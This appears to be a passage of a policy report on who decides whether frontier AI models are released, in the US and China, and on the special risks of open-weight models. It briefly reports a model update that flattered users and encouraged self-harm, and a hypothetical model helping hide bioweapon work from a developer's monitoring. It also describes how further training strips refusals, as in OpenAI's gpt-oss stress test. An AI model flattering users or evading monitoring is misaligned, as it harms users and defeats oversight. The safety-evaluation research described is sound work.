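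Chinese developers have nevertheless become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship model private. The proposed ban may explain part of this, but probably not all of it. Z.AI had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August, two months before the draft. Tencent's chief AI scientist also said that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would become strong enough to do harm.

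### Does China already have a release gate?

Sheehan thinks China has built most of what it needs. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) takes the same position in its title. A Chinese company knows that its results go to the CAC, whereas officials in Washington spent the spring and summer of 2026 arguing over who was in charge. Sheehan expects the CAC to add cyber tests to the existing procedure when hacking becomes as serious a worry as forbidden content. If a Chinese model reached the level of Mythos in one jump, he expects the government to use it first to repair its own systems and critical infrastructure, then give selected companies access, and only later release it to the public, perhaps with open weights at the end. The technology analyst Kevin Xu, interviewed with him, also expects a delay while banks and operators of public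 infrastructure fix their software.

Asia Society sees the gap between expertise and authority in both Washington and Beijing, and concludes that Beijing still has no "clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". But it also describes the CAC's filing system as the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services, so its view is closer to Sheehan's than it sounds. Sheehan is mostly describing who can hold up a release, and he agrees that the required tests don't cover hacking. Asia Society is asking whether anyone has both that power and the ability to judge the danger.

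Sheehan has the better evidence about the CAC's authority. The CAC held up chatbots for months in 2023, and a company that depends on the Chinese market can't easily defy it. The CAC could probably also delay a model informally, whether or not the Measures cover weights, because most large developers will need its cooperation for their next service.

His expectation that the CAC can simply add cyber tests is less convincing. The present tests need questions, answers and somebody to mark them. Hacking tests like UK AISI's also need specialists, simulated networks and a version of the model with fewer refusals, which ordinary API access doesn't provide. Chinese institutes have some of the necessary people, but Asia Society finds no sign that they have links to cyber and biological security experts like CAISI's, or a channel for testing models under classified conditions. Setting these up would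 take much longer than adding a new category of questions to the present tests.

The other difficulty is that the Measures don't require a developer to file before it publishes a model's weights. Sheehan's interviewer, Jordan Schneider, raised the case of a developer that publishes a much stronger model to get ahead of its rivals. Sheehan doubts this will happen. He may be right about the large companies, but his argument depends on their caution and on the CAC's informal influence. If the CAC learned afterwards that the model was dangerous, it could suspend the company's chatbot but could not recall copies of the weights.

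A Chinese company may soon have to make this choice. A co-founder of Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, has predicted a Chinese model as capable as Mythos before the end of 2026. The American think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027.

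## Why has neither government given one body the job?

In the United States, the lack of an evaluator with power over releases is partly deliberate. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to write rules for AI (*National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations*). Beijing has announced no such decision, but its leaders want both open-weight models and firm control, and have had reasons to put off choosing between them. The two governments also share some difficulties that make the job hard to assign, but these don't explain why Washington's testers lack power or why Beijing's regulators have no tests to use.

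### Causes the two countries share

The same frontier model can help with hacking and with biology, but each government has separate departments for network security, health and defence. Asia Society treats this mismatch as a basic reason neither government has given one body the job. The mismatch was visible in the White House in 2026, where officials worried first about cyberattacks. As they turned to biological weapons, senior health officials sometimes had to join the meetings, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report from September.

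Governments have created new bodies for new dangers before. Asia Society cites the Atomic Energy Commission and the financial regulators set up after the 2008 crisis, but notes that such bodies are often created years late. The first nuclear test showed what the weapon could do, and Asia Society expects no comparable moment for AI. Mythos Preview was perhaps the closest so far. A senior official called it a "red flashing light", and Trump signed an order within two months, but both the alarm and the order were about hacking.

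The second problem both governments share is a shortage of experts, because the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. Some White House aides had to learn about AI on the job and asked people in the industry how it worked. The US government can hire from the companies, but Collin Burns lost his post at CAISI after four days because of his earlier job at Anthropic. The shortage is a better explanation for China, where Asia Society finds that government-linked testers have not worked as closely with developers as CAISI has. It doesn't explain why CAISI, which already had skilled testers, never received any power over releases.

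Each government also fears falling behind the other. When Trump called off the signing of an AI order on 21 May, he said he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). But the same rivalry makes other officials want more control. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn* cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worried that light regulation would let rivals exploit American models.

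Being slightly behind the United States gives China a reason to delay creating an evaluator. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cites a Silicon Valley consensus that the best open Chinese models trail the American frontier by about six months. Officials may therefore expect American companies to encounter any new danger first, which would give Beijing time to block a release or require a specific fix. Waiting is risky, though, because the warning time shrinks as Chinese models catch up, and an American company might not publish what went wrong.

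Agencies also compete for the role. Curi's *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that in Washington, the Commerce Department and the White House science office were both seeking influence over AI policy, although a White House spokesperson called this "fake news". National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both wanted closer scrutiny of models but clashed over who should lead. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted with enough urgency. Even if the officials who want more testing prevail, they would still have to settle who does it.

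### The dispute in the White House

The main American dispute is between those officials and the advisers who want fast deployment. A White House team had spent months on the order that Trump abandoned in May. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March but still advised the president, talked him out of signing it in a last-minute call. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, were caught off guard and pressed for a new version, which Trump signed on 2 June.

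It's harder to say how much Sacks changed the order. The Wall Street Journal described the June version as slimmed down. But according to an editor's note to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), the signed text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, the day after the cancelled signing. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of government access instead of 30, a small change in wording that matters a great deal to a developer. However, the review was already planned as voluntary before Sacks's call. A senior official told Politico that the government would get a first look at new models but would not tell companies what they could do.

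Sacks's objection goes beyond that order. In September he told G20 ministers that he opposed a new regulatory body because "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI. He later said that product-liability law and anti-fraud measures were largely sufficient. Before the G20 meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press other members not to set up new AI regulators.

Yet the administration was willing to restrict particular models, and Sacks defended the licence requirement it imposed on Anthropic in June. He warned against abandoning a pro-innovation strategy ("We deviate from that strategy at our peril") only after the White House had also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Officials therefore opposed a permanent licensing body more strongly than licensing itself. A permanent body would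 have needed published rules, which would have limited officials as well as companies.

The industry was divided too. In August, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was promoting an industry-funded body that would set standards for AI, modelled on the one that oversees American brokerage firms. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk told Trump that they preferred the existing approach. They worried about who would run the body and whether it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up. Vice President JD Vance was also suspicious of companies "begging the government to regulate them" and compared their requests to a Trojan horse.

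Political donations don't explain the outcome well, because both sides have given. Greg Brockman, a senior OpenAI executive, and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and groups linked to him, and OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI. On the other side, Huang and Meta have given or pledged money for Trump's White House ballroom. Access to the president seems to matter more. Officials complained to executives that it was hard to build a consensus when chief executives could call Trump directly.

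### Elections and Congress

Changes of administration have made American policy less stable. Joe Biden's executive order asked developers to evaluate their models and report on those with potential military uses, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. Weeks later, Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that, fifteen months after Trump's return, his White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models.

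But CAISI survived the change of president and then signed agreements with more companies. Biden had not given it power to stop a release either, so the election can't be the reason it lacks that power. In China, Xi Jinping has led the country since 2012 and Zhuang Rongwen has run the CAC since 2018. Even with this stable leadership, China still has no evaluator for frontier risks.

The absence of a federal law is a more direct cause. A president can order agencies to use the powers they have, but requiring developers in general to get approval before releasing a model would take an act of Congress. States such as New York and California have passed their own laws on frontier models. In June, members of both parties published a discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress has not passed such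 a law, and the White House's request in March made it less likely that one would create a new regulator. The lack of a law is therefore largely a result of the political opposition. It would not explain China's case, because the CAC held chatbots back in 2023 without an explicit rule.

### Divided authority in Beijing

Asia Society calls China's AI governance "fragmented by design". Since the Communist Party's 2022 congress, Xi has spread responsibility for AI among senior leaders. Cai Qi's posts give him influence over internet regulation and national security. Ding Xuexiang oversees technology policy and economic planning, Zhang Guoqing industry, and He Lifeng finance and trade. A body that could test models and block them would cut across all four portfolios, and whoever controlled it would gain power over the others' work.

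The ministries all want a part in AI policy. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the state planning commission, the industry ministry and the CAC each released their own international plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. This is only modest evidence of rivalry at home, because the plans concerned cooperation abroad.

Divided authority also hasn't stopped Chinese agencies from acting together on chatbots. In April 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the police ministry jointly issued rules on chatbots with humanlike personalities, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Platforms hosting chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users must submit a security assessment. Before that date, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew the feature that let users create such chatbots, and the Shanghai branch of the CAC has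 shut down 14,000 of them. The rules deal partly with emotional dependence and self-harm but also forbid content that endangers national security.

The difference comes from the regulators' purpose. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes control of information as "a core design requirement" of Chinese AI governance. That covers chatbots that form bonds with millions of people, but not a model that can break into a power station, unless it also produces forbidden content. This focus on information is probably the best explanation for what the filing tests contain, and it helps explain why open weights have not alarmed the party. Webster thinks officials are confident that a dissident who ran a downloaded model would still have to reach the public through platforms that check identities and monitor users.

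### Open weights and Xi's speech

China's industrial strategy gives officials a further reason not to block releases. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains open weights as a response to a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. When Chinese developers publish weights, programmers around the world help improve the models, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to run them. The models also spread Chinese technology in poorer countries.

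Cheung and Wang also make an argument about sovereignty, that banks, government offices and the military can run a model offline on secret data only if they have its weights. This is a good reason to give Chinese institutions the weights, but a developer could do so without publishing them. The commercial reasons for publication are stronger. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said his company had to be open to enter the American market, because people there "just don't accept your API".

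A government could still test a model before its developer publishes the weights. The strategy gives a government a reason to avoid delaying or refusing a release, so it explains why a government would be reluctant to use its authority over releases better than it explains why no body does the testing.

Xi called for both openness and control of AI at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. He urged countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and some commentators took this as a promise that Chinese models would stay open. Two days later, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, after keeping the previous version closed. But Xi went on to discuss awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. He also asked for laws, technical monitoring and early-warning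 systems, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

China could keep its most capable models closed without abandoning the phrase about openness. ASPI traces the phrase to a 2017 government plan for AI, written before large language models existed, where it meant sharing technology in general. The word "control" is similarly broad. Experts quoted in DigiChina's *Forum* discuss whether Xi meant controlling models that behave unpredictably or, more widely, preserving human judgement and power.

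Webster reads the speech as evidence that the leadership has not decided how to balance openness and security. The 2023 rules on generative AI also require equal emphasis on development and security, and Xi has paired the two since at least 2014. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) concludes instead that Xi ranked stability ahead of near-term gains. The export controls that two ministries proposed in October fit Webster's reading better, because they would restrict the most capable models but make exceptions for open-source technology.

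Officials had been considering stricter measures even before Xi spoke. Reuters reported earlier in July that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, and that the options included a ban on public release. But at the conference, the heads of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Both reports may be accurate if the ministry had asked for views but not yet made demands.

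Webster doubts that a model's test scores alone would make Chinese officials act. He expects they would act if they saw an attacker with the skill, money and motive to use an open model against China, or a convincing demonstration that such a model could help create a pathogen. Even then, they might require safeguards and still allow open models to be published. He also cautions against treating the lack of a crackdown as a puzzle, since that assumes Chinese leaders see the risk as foreign analysts do.

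### The case for several agencies

A government might also leave the job divided because it thinks that works better. In March, the White House recommended that Congress rely on existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards. This makes some sense, because nuclear scientists with security clearances can judge an answer about weapons design and the NSA can judge a new hacking technique, while a general AI agency would have to recruit or borrow both kinds of specialist.

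Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that if a company needs one office's approval to sell its model, the government can demand concessions in return. It might first ask for protections against cyber weapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel cites China as a warning, where he says a light registration system turned into licensing, though by Sheehan's account filing has since moved back towards registration. The danger of political demands is still real, and a company or politician who wanted to control several agencies would have to win over each of them.

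In 2026, however, dividing the work gave little protection against pressure. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk could talk to Trump, so they didn't have to win over any agency. Officials also stopped CAISI's public reports without publicly explaining why. Lutnick used export-control law to extract promises from Anthropic about its future models, which is close to what Loesel feared from a single gate. Agencies can check one another only if each has some authority of its own and the president or party leadership lets them use it.

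The arrangement also works badly for a model whose risks cross fields. Suppose a model could help a novice design a dangerous virus, get past a laboratory supplier's online checks, and hide the work from the developer's monitoring. For illustration, suppose the novice has a 10% chance of managing each step without the model and 50% with it. Specialists testing any one step would find a fivefold increase in the novice's chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole plan rises from 0.1% to 12.5%, a 125-fold increase.

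The model might stay below every agency's threshold and still be too dangerous to publish. The American review selects models by their hacking scores alone, and China's filing tests need not measure any of the three steps. Specialised agencies could run most of the necessary tests, probably better than a new general agency could, but one body would still have to collect the results and judge the combined risk, and it would need the power to act. That body could be quite small, since it wouldn't need its own virologists or hackers. Specialisation is a good reason to divide the testing among agencies, but it doesn't justify leaving nobody responsible for the final decision.

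## What is different about releasing a model's weights?

A decision to publish a model's weights leaves less room for error because nobody can reverse the release. When the Commerce Department objected to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched the model off within hours and later brought it back with a better filter. If Anthropic had published the weights, neither step would have affected the copies people had already downloaded.

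### A mistake that nobody can recall

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, which was getting more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can take a file down, which makes it harder to find, but copies people have already downloaded still work.

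The developer can't monitor private copies, so it may never learn that its tests missed something. If it finds out, it can publish a corrected version, but users have to install it, and an attacker would keep the old one. The developer can also publish its filters alongside the weights, but users can turn them off.

When the evidence is unclear, developers have a good reason to wait before releasing a model's weights, because they can release them later but can't take them back. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers of open-weight models to start taking precautions at a lower level of capability. The framework comes from Concordia AI and Z.AI. In August, Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good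 at hacking* (2026).

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of added risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is debatable, because the developer of a closed model can stop every agent that runs on its service, while nobody can do that for agents running on private copies.

### What the test has to measure

Further training can remove a model's refusals and leave its abilities intact. OpenAI's researchers did this to gpt-oss before its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and still did well on general tests. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

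*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness, because many developers let customers train a customised version through an online service. Researchers have removed safeguards this way, but the developer of a closed model can inspect the customer's training data, test the customised version and withdraw it. A developer can't do any of this once someone has downloaded the weights.

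A test of the released version mainly shows how the model will behave for people who don't modify it. An evaluator deciding whether to release the weights has to estimate what a capable adversary could do with the model after removing its refusals, training it further in a dangerous field and giving it better tools. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but it beat the human expert baseline after OpenAI gave it extra training.

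In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked, so the example doesn't prove that the model can give working instructions.

The result also depends on how much money, skill and data the evaluator assumes an attacker has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously when users can alter a model. An evaluator can show that one kind of extra training failed to produce a dangerous model, but not that every kind will fail. Attackers can keep trying new methods on the same weights for years.

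### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods, which were probably better than those of most real attackers.

OpenAI's researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they improved its web research and trained it on expert material and on finding errors in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, the level at which the company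 requires stronger safeguards.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. It answered written questions well but was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model.

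The hacking scores hardly changed. The altered model still scored below o3, and neither model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The altered model mismanaged its time, used its tools badly and abandoned promising approaches too early. More training on hacking challenges did little to fix these general failings.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI published the weights partly because of their findings.

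OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They read a draft and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. In response, it added a troubleshooting test whose questions were not available online.

OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations from the reviewers. The first was to give the model several attempts in every test, not just some, and count the best one. The second was to drop an imperfect protocol test from the criteria for High, which OpenAI kept because it had nothing to replace it. The third was to calculate what an attacker could achieve by using a closed model and switching to an open one whenever the closed one refused. OpenAI answered that this would reveal little because closed models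 seldom refused its harmless stand-in questions. That may be true, but if so, the stand-in questions can't be used to measure how much an open model helps with requests that closed models do refuse.

OpenAI was judging its own release, but it tested the right thing, and its errors don't all favour release. It didn't give the Chinese models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But its training sets were small and its tools simple, so a determined attacker might have got more capability from gpt-oss. The conclusion was reasonable for August 2025, but it is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026, which are much better at hacking.

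### Safeguards that could survive release

Extra training can undo a model's refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in its weights. A developer can try to keep that knowledge out by removing dangerous material from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms linked to biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

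The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on the hazardous topics and about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing biology through further training. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps isn't many, since an attacker who can run a hundred can usually run thousands. They think good training data may be the bigger obstacle, because a harmless research dataset and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, a sum that might deter a lone criminal but not a government.

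A filtered model can still use information that a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. This weakness matters less if an attacker could read the paper anyway, but a model may also help explain and apply it. A second safeguard, which disrupted the model's processing of hazardous topics, reduced the problem. No combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied text.

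These models were small, and the researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how well filtering would work on a frontier model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and found that filtering worked better as models grew, which gives some reason for optimism. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

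OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model for which the company had not halved the biology data. Casper and colleagues conclude that results depend heavily on how the filtering is done, and that developers publish too few details for anyone to compare them properly.

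Filtering the training data is already the usual safeguard for specialised biology models. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but had little effect on its ability with other proteins.

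Hacking is a harder case. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question because attack and defence depend on much of the same knowledge. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but a model trained without examples of how software fails would be bad at programming and no use to a defender. Removing texts about hacking also won't remove the ability if, as the gpt-oss results suggest, it depends largely on planning, persistence and skill with tools. The main protection against cyber risks is therefore still the decision about whether and when to publish the weights.

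### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of open weights argue that a dangerous capability isn't enough reason to withhold a model, because attackers may already have it from another source. This is the argument about marginal risk that Anthropic made over Fable 5. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates a baseline, the risk without language models, and then how much the models add. For an open-weight release in 2026, the baseline also has to include the models that attackers can already use. Since defenders will use the new model too, the comparison becomes:

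*net added harm = extra harm by attackers − harm that defenders prevent with the model*

This is the right starting point, because blocking a model that adds no new risk would deprive users of it without making anyone safer. It also fits the US government's position in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency recommended that the government prepare to monitor the risks and act if they grew, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

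The argument is weaker when its supporters assume that anyone could misuse a stronger closed model. A criminal may get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one with filters and monitored accounts. OpenAI compared the biology capabilities of the altered gpt-oss with those of a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent an attacker who had got past o3's protections. For an attacker who couldn't do that, gpt-oss would add more help than the comparison suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that open weights may also make closed models less safe, because attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

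The baseline also rises with each release. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, and OpenAI cited them as evidence that its model would add little risk. The next developer could cite gpt-oss in the same way. If each new model raised an attacker's chance of success by only 5% over the one before, the chance would double after 15 releases (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1). Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. An evaluator therefore needs a fixed limit on risk as well as a comparison with existing models.

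How much defenders gain depends on the field. In cybersecurity, a program's owner can find and repair its flaws using the same model an attacker would use. Two security evaluations found the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But repairs take time, and UK AISI warns that defenders have less of it as open models close the gap with closed ones, The Decoder reports. In biology, defenders can't send out a vaccine as quickly as a software update, so their gain is likely to come much later than the attackers'.

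### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An experiment can measure directly what a model adds to existing tools. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran one in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group of 76 who could use the internet but no AI models, and a group of 77 who could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

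The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but with so few successes, the trial can't rule out a smaller effect that still matters. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed, and at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

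Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the uncertainty range included no effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because beginners learn laboratory technique more easily by watching it.

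The participants used models without the developers' safety classifiers, which makes the trial more relevant to open weights. But nobody had trained those models further to help with biology, and the models are now old. Participants did most of their work with systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. AISI found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If the lag in biology is similar, open-weight models had overtaken most of those in the trial by the spring of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, but a decision about a model released in late 2026 needs a new trial.

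### The benefits of openness

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Researchers can look for bugs and biases and test the model with the same tools an attacker would use. When DeepSeek published R1, for example, safety researchers without links to a major developer could work on a model near the frontier. A public evaluator can also test published weights without the developer's permission, although by then it is too late to prevent the release.

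Defenders can use an open-weight model without sending sensitive data to a supplier or depending on one. Once a model's weights are released, they cannot be recalled. This is a risk if the model is dangerous, but it also protects legitimate users from a company or government that wants to cut them off. The customers who lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days would have kept a downloaded model.

Releasing weights also helps competition, since a small company can build on a published model without paying to train one. Local developers can adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect, and hospitals can use it where privacy rules or poor internet connections make an online service impractical. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread power over AI beyond a few rich countries and companies. These benefits are largest for capable models, so a government that blocked every open-weight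 release of a capable model would give up a great deal.

MacCarthy agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from safety reviews. That seems right, because most of these benefits would survive a few weeks of testing. Blocking a release would sacrifice many more of them, so a government should first have strong evidence that the model adds a serious danger. Tse and colleagues would limit the extra scrutiny to models near the frontier in dangerous fields, which would leave most open-weight developers free to publish as they do now.

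## How much testing do open-weight models get, and what have outside testers found?

Government testers in the United States and Britain have examined several leading Chinese open-weight models, mostly after anyone could download them. The testers estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, and that their safeguards do little to stop a user who wants help with hacking. The public knows less about what the developers tested before release.

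### What developers disclose

If a developer publishes no result for a particular danger, it may never have run the test or may have kept the result private. Z.ai made strong claims about GLM-5.2's coding when it released the model on 16 June 2026, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the company reported no benchmark results on hacking, safeguards or agent security. (Agent security is a model's resistance to instructions that an attacker hides in an email or document to turn the model against its user.) CAISI could see only what Z.ai had published, so Z.ai may have run such tests without reporting them.

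Z.ai disclosed more about GLM-5.3 in August, when its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gave results from three hacking tests. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, and 54.4% on ExploitBench. It also solved 130 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym with a six-hour limit per task, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai lists these scores among the model's strengths, next to its coding results, although it admits the hacking ability developed faster than it expected.

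The card has no results for biology or safeguards. Z.ai probably tested its safeguards but didn't publish the results, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it delayed the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. The card omits what the partners found and what result would have made Z.ai keep the weights private. OpenAI's publications on gpt-oss were much more useful in this respect because they described the attacker OpenAI had in mind, the extra training it gave the model, and the advice it turned down.

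Developers can state what a model is for, but this hardly restricts people who download it. DeepSeek describes V4 as suitable for everyday uses such as answering questions and general agent tasks. Customers of its online service must accept the company's terms, but it releases the weights under the MIT License, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use.

Casper and colleagues think developers currently have little incentive to build strong safeguards for open-weight models or to be transparent about how they manage the models' risks. Developers gain users from a good coding score, but a bad safety result mostly brings them criticism. This may partly explain why SemiAnalysis found published safety results for so few Chinese releases.

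*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety card. For example, the developer would tick a box if it had repeated its safety tests after further training, and would describe how much effort it takes to get past the model's safeguards. An empty box would at least show that the developer hadn't done the test. But the card makes benchmark results optional, so a developer could tick most of the boxes without revealing how dangerous the model was.

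### How far behind the frontier?

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores, it used item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students who answer questions of different difficulty. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is:

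*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

It then fits θ and δ to the results and looks for an earlier American model of similar ability. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

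CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results suggested V4 Pro matched models only two months older. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, while a developer can pick the ones that suit its model. CAISI also included some benchmarks that aren't public. A model may do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the answers. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

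In July, UK AISI published its own estimate, which covered only hacking. It used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks, to compare the results with those of older models, and allowed five attempts at each. It also gave each model ten runs at The Last Ones, the simulated company network. The table shows which closed models the two institutes found comparable with the Chinese ones.

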